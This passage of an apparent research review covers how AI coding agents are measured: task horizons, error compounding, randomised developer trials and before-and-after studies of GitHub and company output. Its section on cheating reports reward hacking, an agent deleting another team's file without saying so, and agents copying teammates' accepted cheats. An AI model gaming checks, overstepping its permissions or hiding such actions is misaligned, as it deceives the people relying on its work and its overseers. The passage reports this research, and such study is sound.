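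Critics also doubt that the horizons describe ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios don't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from models' scores on Epoch's index and the companies' internal work was much less tidy than METR's tasks. But they are a good reason not to assume that an agent with a one-week horizon can take over a week of an employee's work.

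### Whether small errors compound

A common argument holds that agents must fail at long tasks because small errors accumulate. If an agent makes a fatal mistake in a share ε of its steps, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability

(1 − ε)^*n*.

With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent would complete 37% of 100-step tasks but only 5% of 300-step tasks. Coding agents sometimes take hundreds of steps, so on this reasoning even a very accurate model would be unsuitable for long tasks.

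The formula assumes that agents never repair their mistakes, but coding agents repair many of them. In the auth.ts example, an agent that edits the wrong line will see the tests fail and can try again. If it catches and corrects nine mistakes out of ten, the rate of fatal errors drops from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 300 steps rises from 5% to 74%. Success still declines as tasks get longer, but much more slowly. The formula also shows how modest improvements in a model can have large effects. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the rate of uncorrected errors doubles that length.

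The formula also assumes that every step is equally risky and that errors are independent, but METR's data suggest otherwise. GPT-5 attempted each task six times, and on about two-thirds of the tasks of around two hours, it either succeeded every time or failed every time. If its failures had come from independent errors at a constant rate, this would have happened on only a few per cent of those tasks. GPT-5's success evidently depended more on what a task required than on how many chances there were to make an error.

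Fithian's analysis also conflicts with a constant error rate. A 30-minute task gives an agent many more opportunities for error than a two-minute one, yet the 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult. Length did matter above 30 minutes. This could be because longer tasks contain more steps that can go wrong, or because they are more likely to contain something the agent cannot do at all. METR's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

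An agent can correct itself only if it gets some sign of a mistake, such as a failed test. But an agent that has misunderstood the request may write tests that confirm the misunderstanding. GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment at Epoch failed in a similar way, because nothing stopped the later steps from building on the first mistake. The compounding argument is still a good one for such errors.

Developers can add a second agent to check the first, but the checker may miss the same mistakes. Suppose the first agent gets 10% of tasks wrong. If the checker independently misses one mistake in ten, only 1% of tasks end with an undetected error. If it misses half of them because it reasons in the same way, the figure is 5%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents using the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates how often both fail.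 In other experiments they cite, where agents passed work down a hierarchy, agents in longer chains broke more rules about what they could do, even when they completed more of the work.

### How often agents cheat

An agent can also pass an automatic check without doing the job, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for this in its results, and changes the scores where necessary. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

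*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Each model attempts each version of a scenario five times. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or oversteps a boundary. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in file storage that several software teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

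| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so companies cannot easily train models on them. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be explained by chance in a few runs, and it should matter to anyone choosing a model for unsupervised work. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol is too small to mean much.

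These rates are averages over the scenarios, so, like an average success rate, they don't show whether the failures are concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across all of them. A model that cheats every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others has the same 8% rate as one that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario. A company could avoid using the first model for the kinds of jobs where it cheats, but it would have to monitor the second on every job.

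A model's tendency to cheat also depends on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. The agents then moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

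Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a team. Developers who run many agents on one project may need to remove rejected work from the shared record before other agents can see it.

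## Randomised trials of developers with and without AI

Benchmarks measure what an agent does alone, but buyers want to know how much sooner a developer finishes with its help. Comparing developers who use agents with those who don't is a poor way to find out, because the users may be more skilled, work on newer projects where everything goes faster, or save the agent for tasks that suit it. Biases like these, which arise because the people or tasks in the two groups differ, are called selection effects.

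In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, in this case access to AI. Researchers can then attribute a difference in results to the treatment rather than to existing differences between the groups, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains. Chance can still produce unequal groups, especially in a small trial, and the confidence interval around a result shows how much uncertainty this leaves.

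Randomisation allows a fair comparison of work with and without AI, but only for the developers and tasks in the trial. If the developers who would gain most from AI don't take part, the trial can correctly measure the effect on participants but underestimate the effect on developers in general.

### Company trials of autocomplete

The first widely quoted result came from a trial of Copilot when it was still an autocomplete tool. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, the trial had 95 participants and GitHub's own researchers measured the results. Such web servers are common in the public code that models learn from, so the task favoured the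 AI.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues later ran trials with 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) puts the average gain at 26%, mostly among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well had little or no measurable gain.

Peng and colleagues' 55.8% is a reduction in time on a fixed task, while Cui and colleagues' 26% is an increase in pull requests. Someone who needs 55.8% less time per task could finish 126% more tasks in a day, so the drop from the first trial to the second was much larger than the rough halving that *Vibe Coding* describes. Pull requests are also an unreliable measure of output, because a developer with AI may split the same work into more of them.

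Such mismatches are common. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity or related concepts, of which a typical study used five. They concluded that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple conclusion that holds in every setting.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

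METR designed its first trial to avoid both problems by using real work and an outcome that AI could not inflate. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on them for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 commits. METR paid them $150 an hour.

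Each developer listed real issues to work on, such as bugs and new features, and broke up any that would take more than about two hours. The developer then forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. After that, a random draw equivalent to a coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. Because the list came first, developers could not make AI look productive by dividing the work into smaller pieces afterwards. Each developer also did some tasks under each condition, so a fast developer would not favour either condition in the results.

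When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could not even use AI autocomplete. They usually recorded their screens, submitted a pull request as they normally would, made the changes reviewers asked for and reported how long they had spent.

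They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty with the equation

log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F*.

*T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it wasn't, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The coefficient β measures the effect of AI, and *e*^β − 1 converts it to a percentage change in time. Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer before adjusting for the forecast and 19% longer after, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the adjusted estimate.

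Tasks took about 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts, who knew the design of the trial, predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. After finishing the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The developers could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without), but they were wrong about the effect of AI. One reason may be that nobody does the same task twice, so a developer never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time. After the trial, 69% of participants kept using Cursor, so they evidently found some benefit in it.

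### Why AI slowed the developers down

Screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it and doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

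- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so used it when it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done before than on unfamiliar ones. One developer estimated that AI saved three hours on a first attempt at using Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points such as before a commit.
- The projects were large and complex, and the models sometimes made unwanted changes elsewhere in the code.
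- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to the code they did accept.
- Much of what the developers knew about their projects was not written down anywhere, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because older software depended on it.

These findings are tentative, because the trial was too small to test the five explanations separately. The last four explain why AI was of little use on these tasks, but a developer who noticed that could have stopped using it and lost little. The first, the mistaken belief that AI was saving time, helps explain why developers kept using it.

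For ten other explanations of the slowdown, the evidence was mixed or missing. For example, developers may have done more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance in a trial this small, and the developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the rest.

The evidence counted against the last six possible explanations for the slowdown. Some developers used a different editor when AI was banned, but those who used similar editors throughout still took 24% longer with AI. Developers rarely broke the ban, using AI in three of the 54 recordings where it was forbidden. They accidentally left seven tasks without AI and six with it unfinished, but those who finished everything still took 21% longer with AI. Measuring time by the length of the recordings instead of developers'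 own timekeeping gave almost the same result.

### Objections to the trial

The trial had only sixteen developers, and the lower end of the interval, a 2% slowdown, is close to no effect. The interval was somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues calculated it in a way that allows for the choice of developers as well as tasks. The slowdown was similar under every method of estimation they tried. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI didn't save these developers much time, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down. It is very good evidence that they misjudged the effect, since the 20% saving they believed in is far outside the interval.

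Many readers also objected that the developers knew the code unusually well. Becker and colleagues agree, and say the result is compatible with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They do not claim that AI slows down most developers. The setting was narrow but still relevant, because experienced people maintaining large, old systems do a lot of important work.

The objection that participants lacked practice with agents is harder to settle. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although METR gave everyone basic training. Those with earlier experience were slowed down about as much as those without, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference. The one developer thought to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor took roughly 25% less time with AI, which some took as a sign that the result depended on skill. After publication,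 a second participant told METR about a mistake on the questionnaire and turned out to have over 100 hours of experience. That developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks in the over-50-hours group reduced its estimated time saving to about zero. Two developers are too few to show whether hundreds of hours of practice would help.

The trial's most important limitation as evidence about today's agents is the tools developers used. They used Cursor's agent or a similar feature in only 55% of the tasks where they could use AI, and Cursor's chat window in 48%. They did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before even Claude Opus 4 was released. Becker and colleagues wrote that more reliable or faster AI could save time in the same setting.

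### The follow-up with late-2025 agents

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results six months later in a post, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and less mature. Developers again listed their tasks before a random draw decided which ones they could use AI on, but by this time many were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

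| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, 10 returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, 47 new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% longer |

METR's post gives the two later results as a "speedup" of -18% and -4%. These figures are changes in the time a task takes, so the minus signs mean that developers finished sooner with AI. Several websites have misread them as slowdowns. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent analysis of the published data, the blogger TFD (2026) confirms the correct reading and calculates that developers in the whole sample took 6% less time with AI.

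Both later intervals include zero, so taken at face value the trial shows neither a clear time saving nor a clear slowdown. But the results make a slowdown as large as the original 19% unlikely for either group. The change from 19% longer to 18% less is also a less precise measure of improvement than it appears, because the first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second covers only the ten who returned.

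### Why METR distrusts its own estimate

METR warned that the new data gave an "unreliable signal" of how AI was affecting developers, mainly because they had come to like AI so much that they no longer wanted to take part in an experiment that took it away.

Some developers refused to join or dropped out because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. One of the original participants wanted to help update the results but was torn, and said "I really like using AI!" If the developers who refused or dropped out were also the ones who saved the most time with AI, the measured saving is too small.

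Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Such a task would have shown a time saving of 90%, but the trial didn't include it.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, so it saves 21.5% overall. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. That figure is correct for those seven tasks, because a coin flip decided which of them were done with AI, but it understates the saving across all ten.

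Pay had also fallen, from $150 an hour to $50. This probably made both problems worse, because a smaller fee is less likely to persuade someone to give up a tool they value. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Still, the pay cut makes the two trials harder to compare, since developers who accept $50 an hour may differ in other ways from those who accept $150.

Another problem was timekeeping. Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes while the developer does something else, and the developer then spends ten minutes checking the result. The developer could report 50 minutes or ten. Reporting 50 hides most of the benefit of working in parallel, while reporting ten may exaggerate it by leaving out the time lost in switching between tasks. METR calls these times unreliable but doesn't say which way the errors go.

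Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slow ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look quicker than it was, again making AI look less useful. Others reported that the quality of their code, or the amount of tests and documentation they wrote, differed between work done with AI and without it. These differences could bias the result in either direction, depending on which work was better.

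METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the time AI saved these developers. It believes developers were saving more time in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for how much more. It bases that belief partly on conversations with participants, whose impressions had been badly wrong in the first trial.

The argument that the trial missed the biggest savings has the same weakness. Developers withheld tasks on which they *expected* AI to help, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be mistaken. But the bias would be real even if developers misjudged the size of the savings, as long as they were roughly right about which tasks benefit more than others. TFD's analysis gives this some support. On tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, they took 12% less time with it, compared with 5% less on the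 rest. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a bigger difference, so the real gap may be smaller.

TFD also made a rough correction for the missing data. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled those in the sample with the largest savings, the overall saving would rise from 6% to 20%. TFD deliberately made choices that favoured a large saving, but the figure could still be too low if the missing cases were unlike anything in the sample, as the task that took two hours instead of 20 would have been. Nobody timed the missing work, so the data cannot show whether 20% is too low.

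As in METR's analysis of transcripts, the time saved may overstate the value gained, because some participants said they had started choosing tasks that suited agents. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey published in May.

### An agent against a simpler chatbot

Researchers can avoid selective submission by giving everyone the same task. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe, in which each player places two symbols per turn. The students earned extra course credit for taking part.

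The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two assistants. One was an interactive agent that edited the student's files and showed each change for approval. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and was limited to explaining syntax and supplying generic snippets of up to five lines, so the student had to write most of the code. Both used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The researchers chose a limited chatbot over a ban on AI because study participants often break such bans.

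Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the 15 requirements than those with the chatbot. Knowledge of web programming made a difference to how well students did with the chatbot, but students with the agent did equally well whether they knew a little or a lot.

The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only short excerpts of it. Those who had used the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which researchers usually call a large effect. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add three features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better at this, but only because it started from more complete programs. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

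A trial that only measures the time until the code works can therefore miss a drawback that appears the next time someone has to change it by hand. It is unclear how large this drawback is in professional work, because the students had spent less than an hour on their programs, and a developer who used an agent for the first version would normally have it for the second as well. Balepur and colleagues also found that students who pasted in the instructions or automatically accepted changes understood less. But students were not randomly assigned to work in these ways, so less engaged students may have been more likely to do both.

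The result doesn't contradict METR's first trial. Participants wrote a small program from scratch with no special knowledge of it, and Becker and colleagues expected AI to help with that kind of work. But the comparison was with a deliberately restricted chatbot, so it doesn't measure how much time an agent saves over no AI.

### Two models on the same task

After its second trial, METR considered several new designs. It could run shorter experiments with higher pay, so that more people would agree to work without AI. It could assign each developer to work either always or never with AI, which would remove the incentive to withhold particular tasks but would deter even more of the people who rely on AI. Or it could set a fixed task.

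METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants worked on the same task with AI. The pilot randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months apart. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing AI model).

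People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The design deals with the main problems of the second trial because participants can all use AI and don't choose their tasks.

It also changes the question. To get from this result to the effect of having AI at all, one would need to know how Opus 4.6 compares with working unaided:

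speed with Fable 5 ÷ speed without AI = 1.8 × (speed with Opus 4.6 ÷ speed without AI).

If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast as they would have been without AI. If people using Opus 4.6 instead took 19% longer than they would have without AI, like the developers in early 2025, Fable 5 made them only about 1.5 times as fast. The pilot did not compare Opus 4.6 with working without AI, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

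It can measure progress from one model to the next, and a difference this large over four months suggests that trials of agents go out of date quickly. It is uncertain how far the figure applies to other work. Like Shopify's work on Liquid, the task had an easily measured goal, which suits agents. A better model may also help less when a developer has to work out what users want or fit a change into a large, old system.

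People with Fable 5 did not necessarily get 1.8 times as much done in the full eight hours. The easiest improvements to a script usually come first, so the hours after they matched the other group's final result may have added less. The clock counted only active human time, so the saving in total elapsed time could be larger or smaller than 45%, depending on how long people waited for the model and for test runs.

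## Comparisons before and after adoption

METR's second trial ran into difficulty because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Researchers can avoid that problem by letting developers work as they like and comparing their output before and after they adopt an agent. Such studies can cover many thousands of developers and follow their work from writing code to the finished product. But developers and companies choose whether and when to adopt, so researchers have to estimate what the adopters would have produced without an agent.

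### How the comparisons work

An *event study* lines up developers by the date they adopted a tool and tracks their output for some weeks before and after. It assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. *Difference-in-differences* relaxes that assumption by adding a comparison group. Suppose a team finishes 20 tasks a month before it adopts an agent and 26 afterwards, while a similar team without an agent goes from 20 to 23. The second team's improvement suggests that the first would have gained three tasks anyway. The estimated effect of the agent is therefore the other three tasks, or 15% of the original output rather than 30%.

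This method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the agent, the adopters' output would have changed as much as the comparison group's did. Keen developers may adopt first and may always have written twice as much code as everyone else, but the method still works if their output would have changed as much as everyone else's without the agent. It fails if they adopt just when their output was about to rise anyway. For example, a developer may install Claude Code on the day they start a new project, and some of that week's extra commits would have happened without it.

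Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed the same trend before adoption. If they did, the result is more credible, but the check cannot detect other changes that happened at the same time as adoption. People in the comparison group must also not be using agents, which is hard to confirm because many agents leave no trace in public code.

### What happened to adopters' output on GitHub

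Demirer and colleagues identified adopters from Microsoft's internal records of Copilot use and from public traces such as CLAUDE.md files and Codex's branch names. They paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, using that developer's output from exactly one year earlier. The non-adopter had to have been about as active as the adopter over the preceding 12 weeks and to have opened a pull request on the matching date.

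The pull request matters because people tend to try new tools when they are busy, and comparing them with people in a quiet spell would make any tool look good. Taking the comparison group from a year earlier makes it less likely that its members were using agents without the study detecting it. But if activity on GitHub grew faster in one year than in the other for unrelated reasons, the difference would count as an effect of the tool.

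The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Earlier weeks are less informative, because output jumps while people experiment.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
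| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The last column is the rounded sum of the others. It combines autocomplete figures from developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 with agent figures from developers who adopted agents in 2025, so it does not describe any single group. The totals of 180% for commits and 30% for releases apply to a developer who adopts every generation of tool. For interactive agents alone, the figures are 109% and 20%.

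Demirer and colleagues calculated a percentage change for each developer and then averaged the changes, so these percentages also don't measure the growth in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by 11%. This matters because the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter, who wrote most of the code.

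### Whether the agents caused the increase

To find out how much of the increase came from developers adopting during a busy spell, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. These were GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program so that it runs the same way on different machines. Commits more than doubled in the first week after developers adopted either product, but most of the increase soon faded. By weeks 21 to 30, they found no lasting effect for GitHub Pro and an increase of 23% for Docker.

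Docker may itself make developers more productive, so the 23% may overstate the bias. Subtracting it from the 109% for interactive agents still leaves a large increase. The autocomplete estimate is roughly in line with the randomised company trials of Copilot by Cui and colleagues, which suggests that the method does not greatly exaggerate the effect, at least for that tool.

The tests with Docker and GitHub Pro are less reassuring about people who adopt an agent to start an ambitious project. Few people start such a project because they have discovered Docker, but some do because they think an agent makes it feasible. If they are right, the project is part of the agent's benefit. But if they would have started it anyway, the study overstates the agent's effect, and these tests would not reveal the error.

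The timing of the effect is some further evidence that the tools themselves matter. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect on commits declined and levelled off while Anthropic's best models were Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 was released in late November 2025. There was no such rise among early users of Copilot's autocomplete, whose model did not change during the study. This fits developers' reports of a sudden improvement that winter, though the comparison covers only a few weeks of Opus 4.5.

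The estimate for releases is much less reliable than the one for commits. It includes only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. Among Claude Code adopters, that left 2,800 of about 17,300 people. This excludes anyone who first published software with an agent's help. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters, but the estimates were about 1% for Copilot's interactive agent and 0% for Codex. Claude Code may be better, or it may attract more skilled developers, but we can't tell which from this study.

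### Why the gains shrink between code and release

The model in which Demirer and colleagues treat human effort as the limit at each stage is a *weak-link* model, named after the idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. At their estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, multiplying the supply from one stage by *A* multiplies output at the next stage by

(θ*A*⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3),

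where θ is the weight on the supply from the stage before.

With θ set to one half for illustration, a 2.8-fold rise in code raises output at the next stage by a factor of

(½ × 2.8⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24.

That is already close to 1.26, the limit if the supply of code were unlimited. Demirer and colleagues fitted the formula to the autocomplete results and got a best value of 0.75 for θ. With that value, a 2.8-fold rise in code raises output at the next stage by a factor of 1.52, and the limit is 1.59.

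Applying the formula repeatedly gives a prediction for each later stage. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%. From that figure, the fitted model predicts increases of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36% measured), 19% in pull requests (11% measured), 13% in projects (14% measured) and 9% in releases (10% measured). The match is good, but the model has two fitted parameters and only five results to match.

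In the fitted model, five stages separate lines of code from releases, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must do more than produce code. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the intermediate stages, where files, commits and pull requests increased much more than the model predicts. They attribute the gap to agents helping directly at those stages, for instance by summarising changes. The gap could also mean that a model fitted to autocomplete describes agents badly.

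Improvements near the end of the chain increase releases more, because fewer stages remain to reduce their effect. On the same assumptions, a tool that raised the number of pull requests by 30% would increase releases by about 13%, more than unlimited code would.

The main weakness of these calculations is that they assume human effort at the later stages never changes. A developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing at roughly 25% to 35% of the work of developing software. If agents reduced that part to nothing and developers spread the freed time evenly over everything else, output would rise by at most 33% to 54%, a much higher limit than 9%.

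### More apps, but no more use of them

Total activity on GitHub shows a similar pattern. The numbers of merged pull requests and new public projects grew steadily between 2019 and 2024, then rose well above that trend from early 2025. Merged pull requests exceeded the trend by more than new projects did.

Demirer and colleagues checked app stores to see whether the extra software reached users. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps was 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and reached about 100,000 a month by April 2026. On the Google Play Store, new apps had declined for years to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to around 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026, although that increase began before agents arrived. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

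Total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores with usage figures. The researchers measured use by ratings on Apple's store and by downloads on the other two. The share of new Apple apps that got fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did not help people find something that suited them better, but their figures don't establish this. The share of Apple apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, while the number of new apps roughly doubled. The number that found a small audience may therefore have increased, and some of those users may have preferred the new app to what they used before.

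The app-store comparison has no control group, so it cannot show whether agents caused the changes. It also leaves out improvements to existing apps, which most professional developers work on, and covers barely a year of releases made with agents. It is good evidence that agents had not produced a wave of popular new consumer apps by early 2026, but weak evidence about the value of software as a whole.

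### Inside several hundred companies

Most commercial software never appears on public GitHub. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies it through records from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version covers January 2021 to March 2026 and includes 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million events, including code changes, task records and calendar entries.

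The firms adopted AI at different times, so those that had not yet adopted it could serve as a comparison group for those that had. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing was partly accidental, because buying software involves trials, legal approval and security checks that take longer at some firms than at others. This makes the parallel-trends assumption more plausible for firms than for individuals, who can install an agent whenever they like. Some concern remains, since a well-run firm may both complete its checks sooner and improve faster.

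After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The corresponding effects for the earlier generation of AI assistants were 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the effect on commits was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting issues that teams had marked as resolved in Jira, a widely used program for tracking tasks. Teams normally mark an issue as resolved once the code is in use. The study also counted completed "epics", Jira's term for whole projects or features made up of many issues. Agents had no significant effect on either count, and the estimates ruled out an increase in output of more than 12%.

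They found that code review was the explanation. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers had more pull requests to handle and more work to do on each one. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on the French technology site Developpez, reports that review times rose by 49% and requests for revisions nearly doubled. These figures appear to come from this version of the study.

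Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment either. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total workforce, but they are much less precise for engineers, where a fall of up to 13.8% remains possible.

A revision in November changed the figures somewhat. The newsletter article *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the new ones.

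| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms studied | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | not significant; above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline |

The new estimate of the increase in resolved issues is slightly above the upper limit in the August version. The revision adds five months in which firms had better models, but it also covers a different set of firms, and either difference could explain the change. Anyone who cites the August version as proof that agents add nothing to finished software is relying on an estimate that the revision has replaced.

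The review problem remained in the new data. The time from opening a pull request to approving it rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review took 58.5% longer.

The firms' increases in code are much smaller than those on GitHub. One reason is that Chen and Stratton measured the effect of a firm adopting an agent, even if many of its developers rarely used it, whereas Demirer and colleagues followed individual users. Another is that the GitHub averages give a person who makes one commit every two weeks as much weight as a full-time programmer. The two studies agree more closely on how much of the increase in pull requests carries through to finished work. On GitHub, the increase in releases was about 31% of the increase in pull requests for interactive agents. In the firms, the increase in resolved issues was about 38% of the increase in pull requests. The measures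 differ, so the similarity may be partly luck, but two independent datasets suggest that the gain shrinks after the pull request stage.

### Speed and code quality

Studies of Cursor also find that developers produce more. According to Demirer and colleagues, two other studies of agents, one of them Suproteem Sarkar's *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* (2026), report productivity gains of 35% to 40%. That range is close to the November figure for pull requests at Jellyfish's customers and far from the 19% slowdown in METR's first trial. In a separate paper, Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi found that users sent Cursor's agent 44% more messages a week after the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, mostly for more complex tasks. The increase shows that developers wanted to use the better models more, but it doesn't measure how much work they finished.

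*Speed at the Cost of Quality*, by He, Miller and colleagues, reported less encouraging results for Cursor. It concluded that open-source projects using Cursor had faster work in the short term and more complex code in the long term. The paper first came out in November 2025, so its results describe agents from before the improvement that winter.

Complexity matters because people and agents have to understand code before they can safely change it. If an agent adds a feature quickly but scatters the logic over ten files, the next change takes longer, which cancels some of the time saved. A study that lasts only a few weeks would miss this slowdown. Demirer and colleagues followed developers for 30 weeks and found that the effect of interactive agents on commits did not decline after the initial excitement had passed. But commits are a poor test of this slowdown, because developers also make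 many commits when they untangle bad code.

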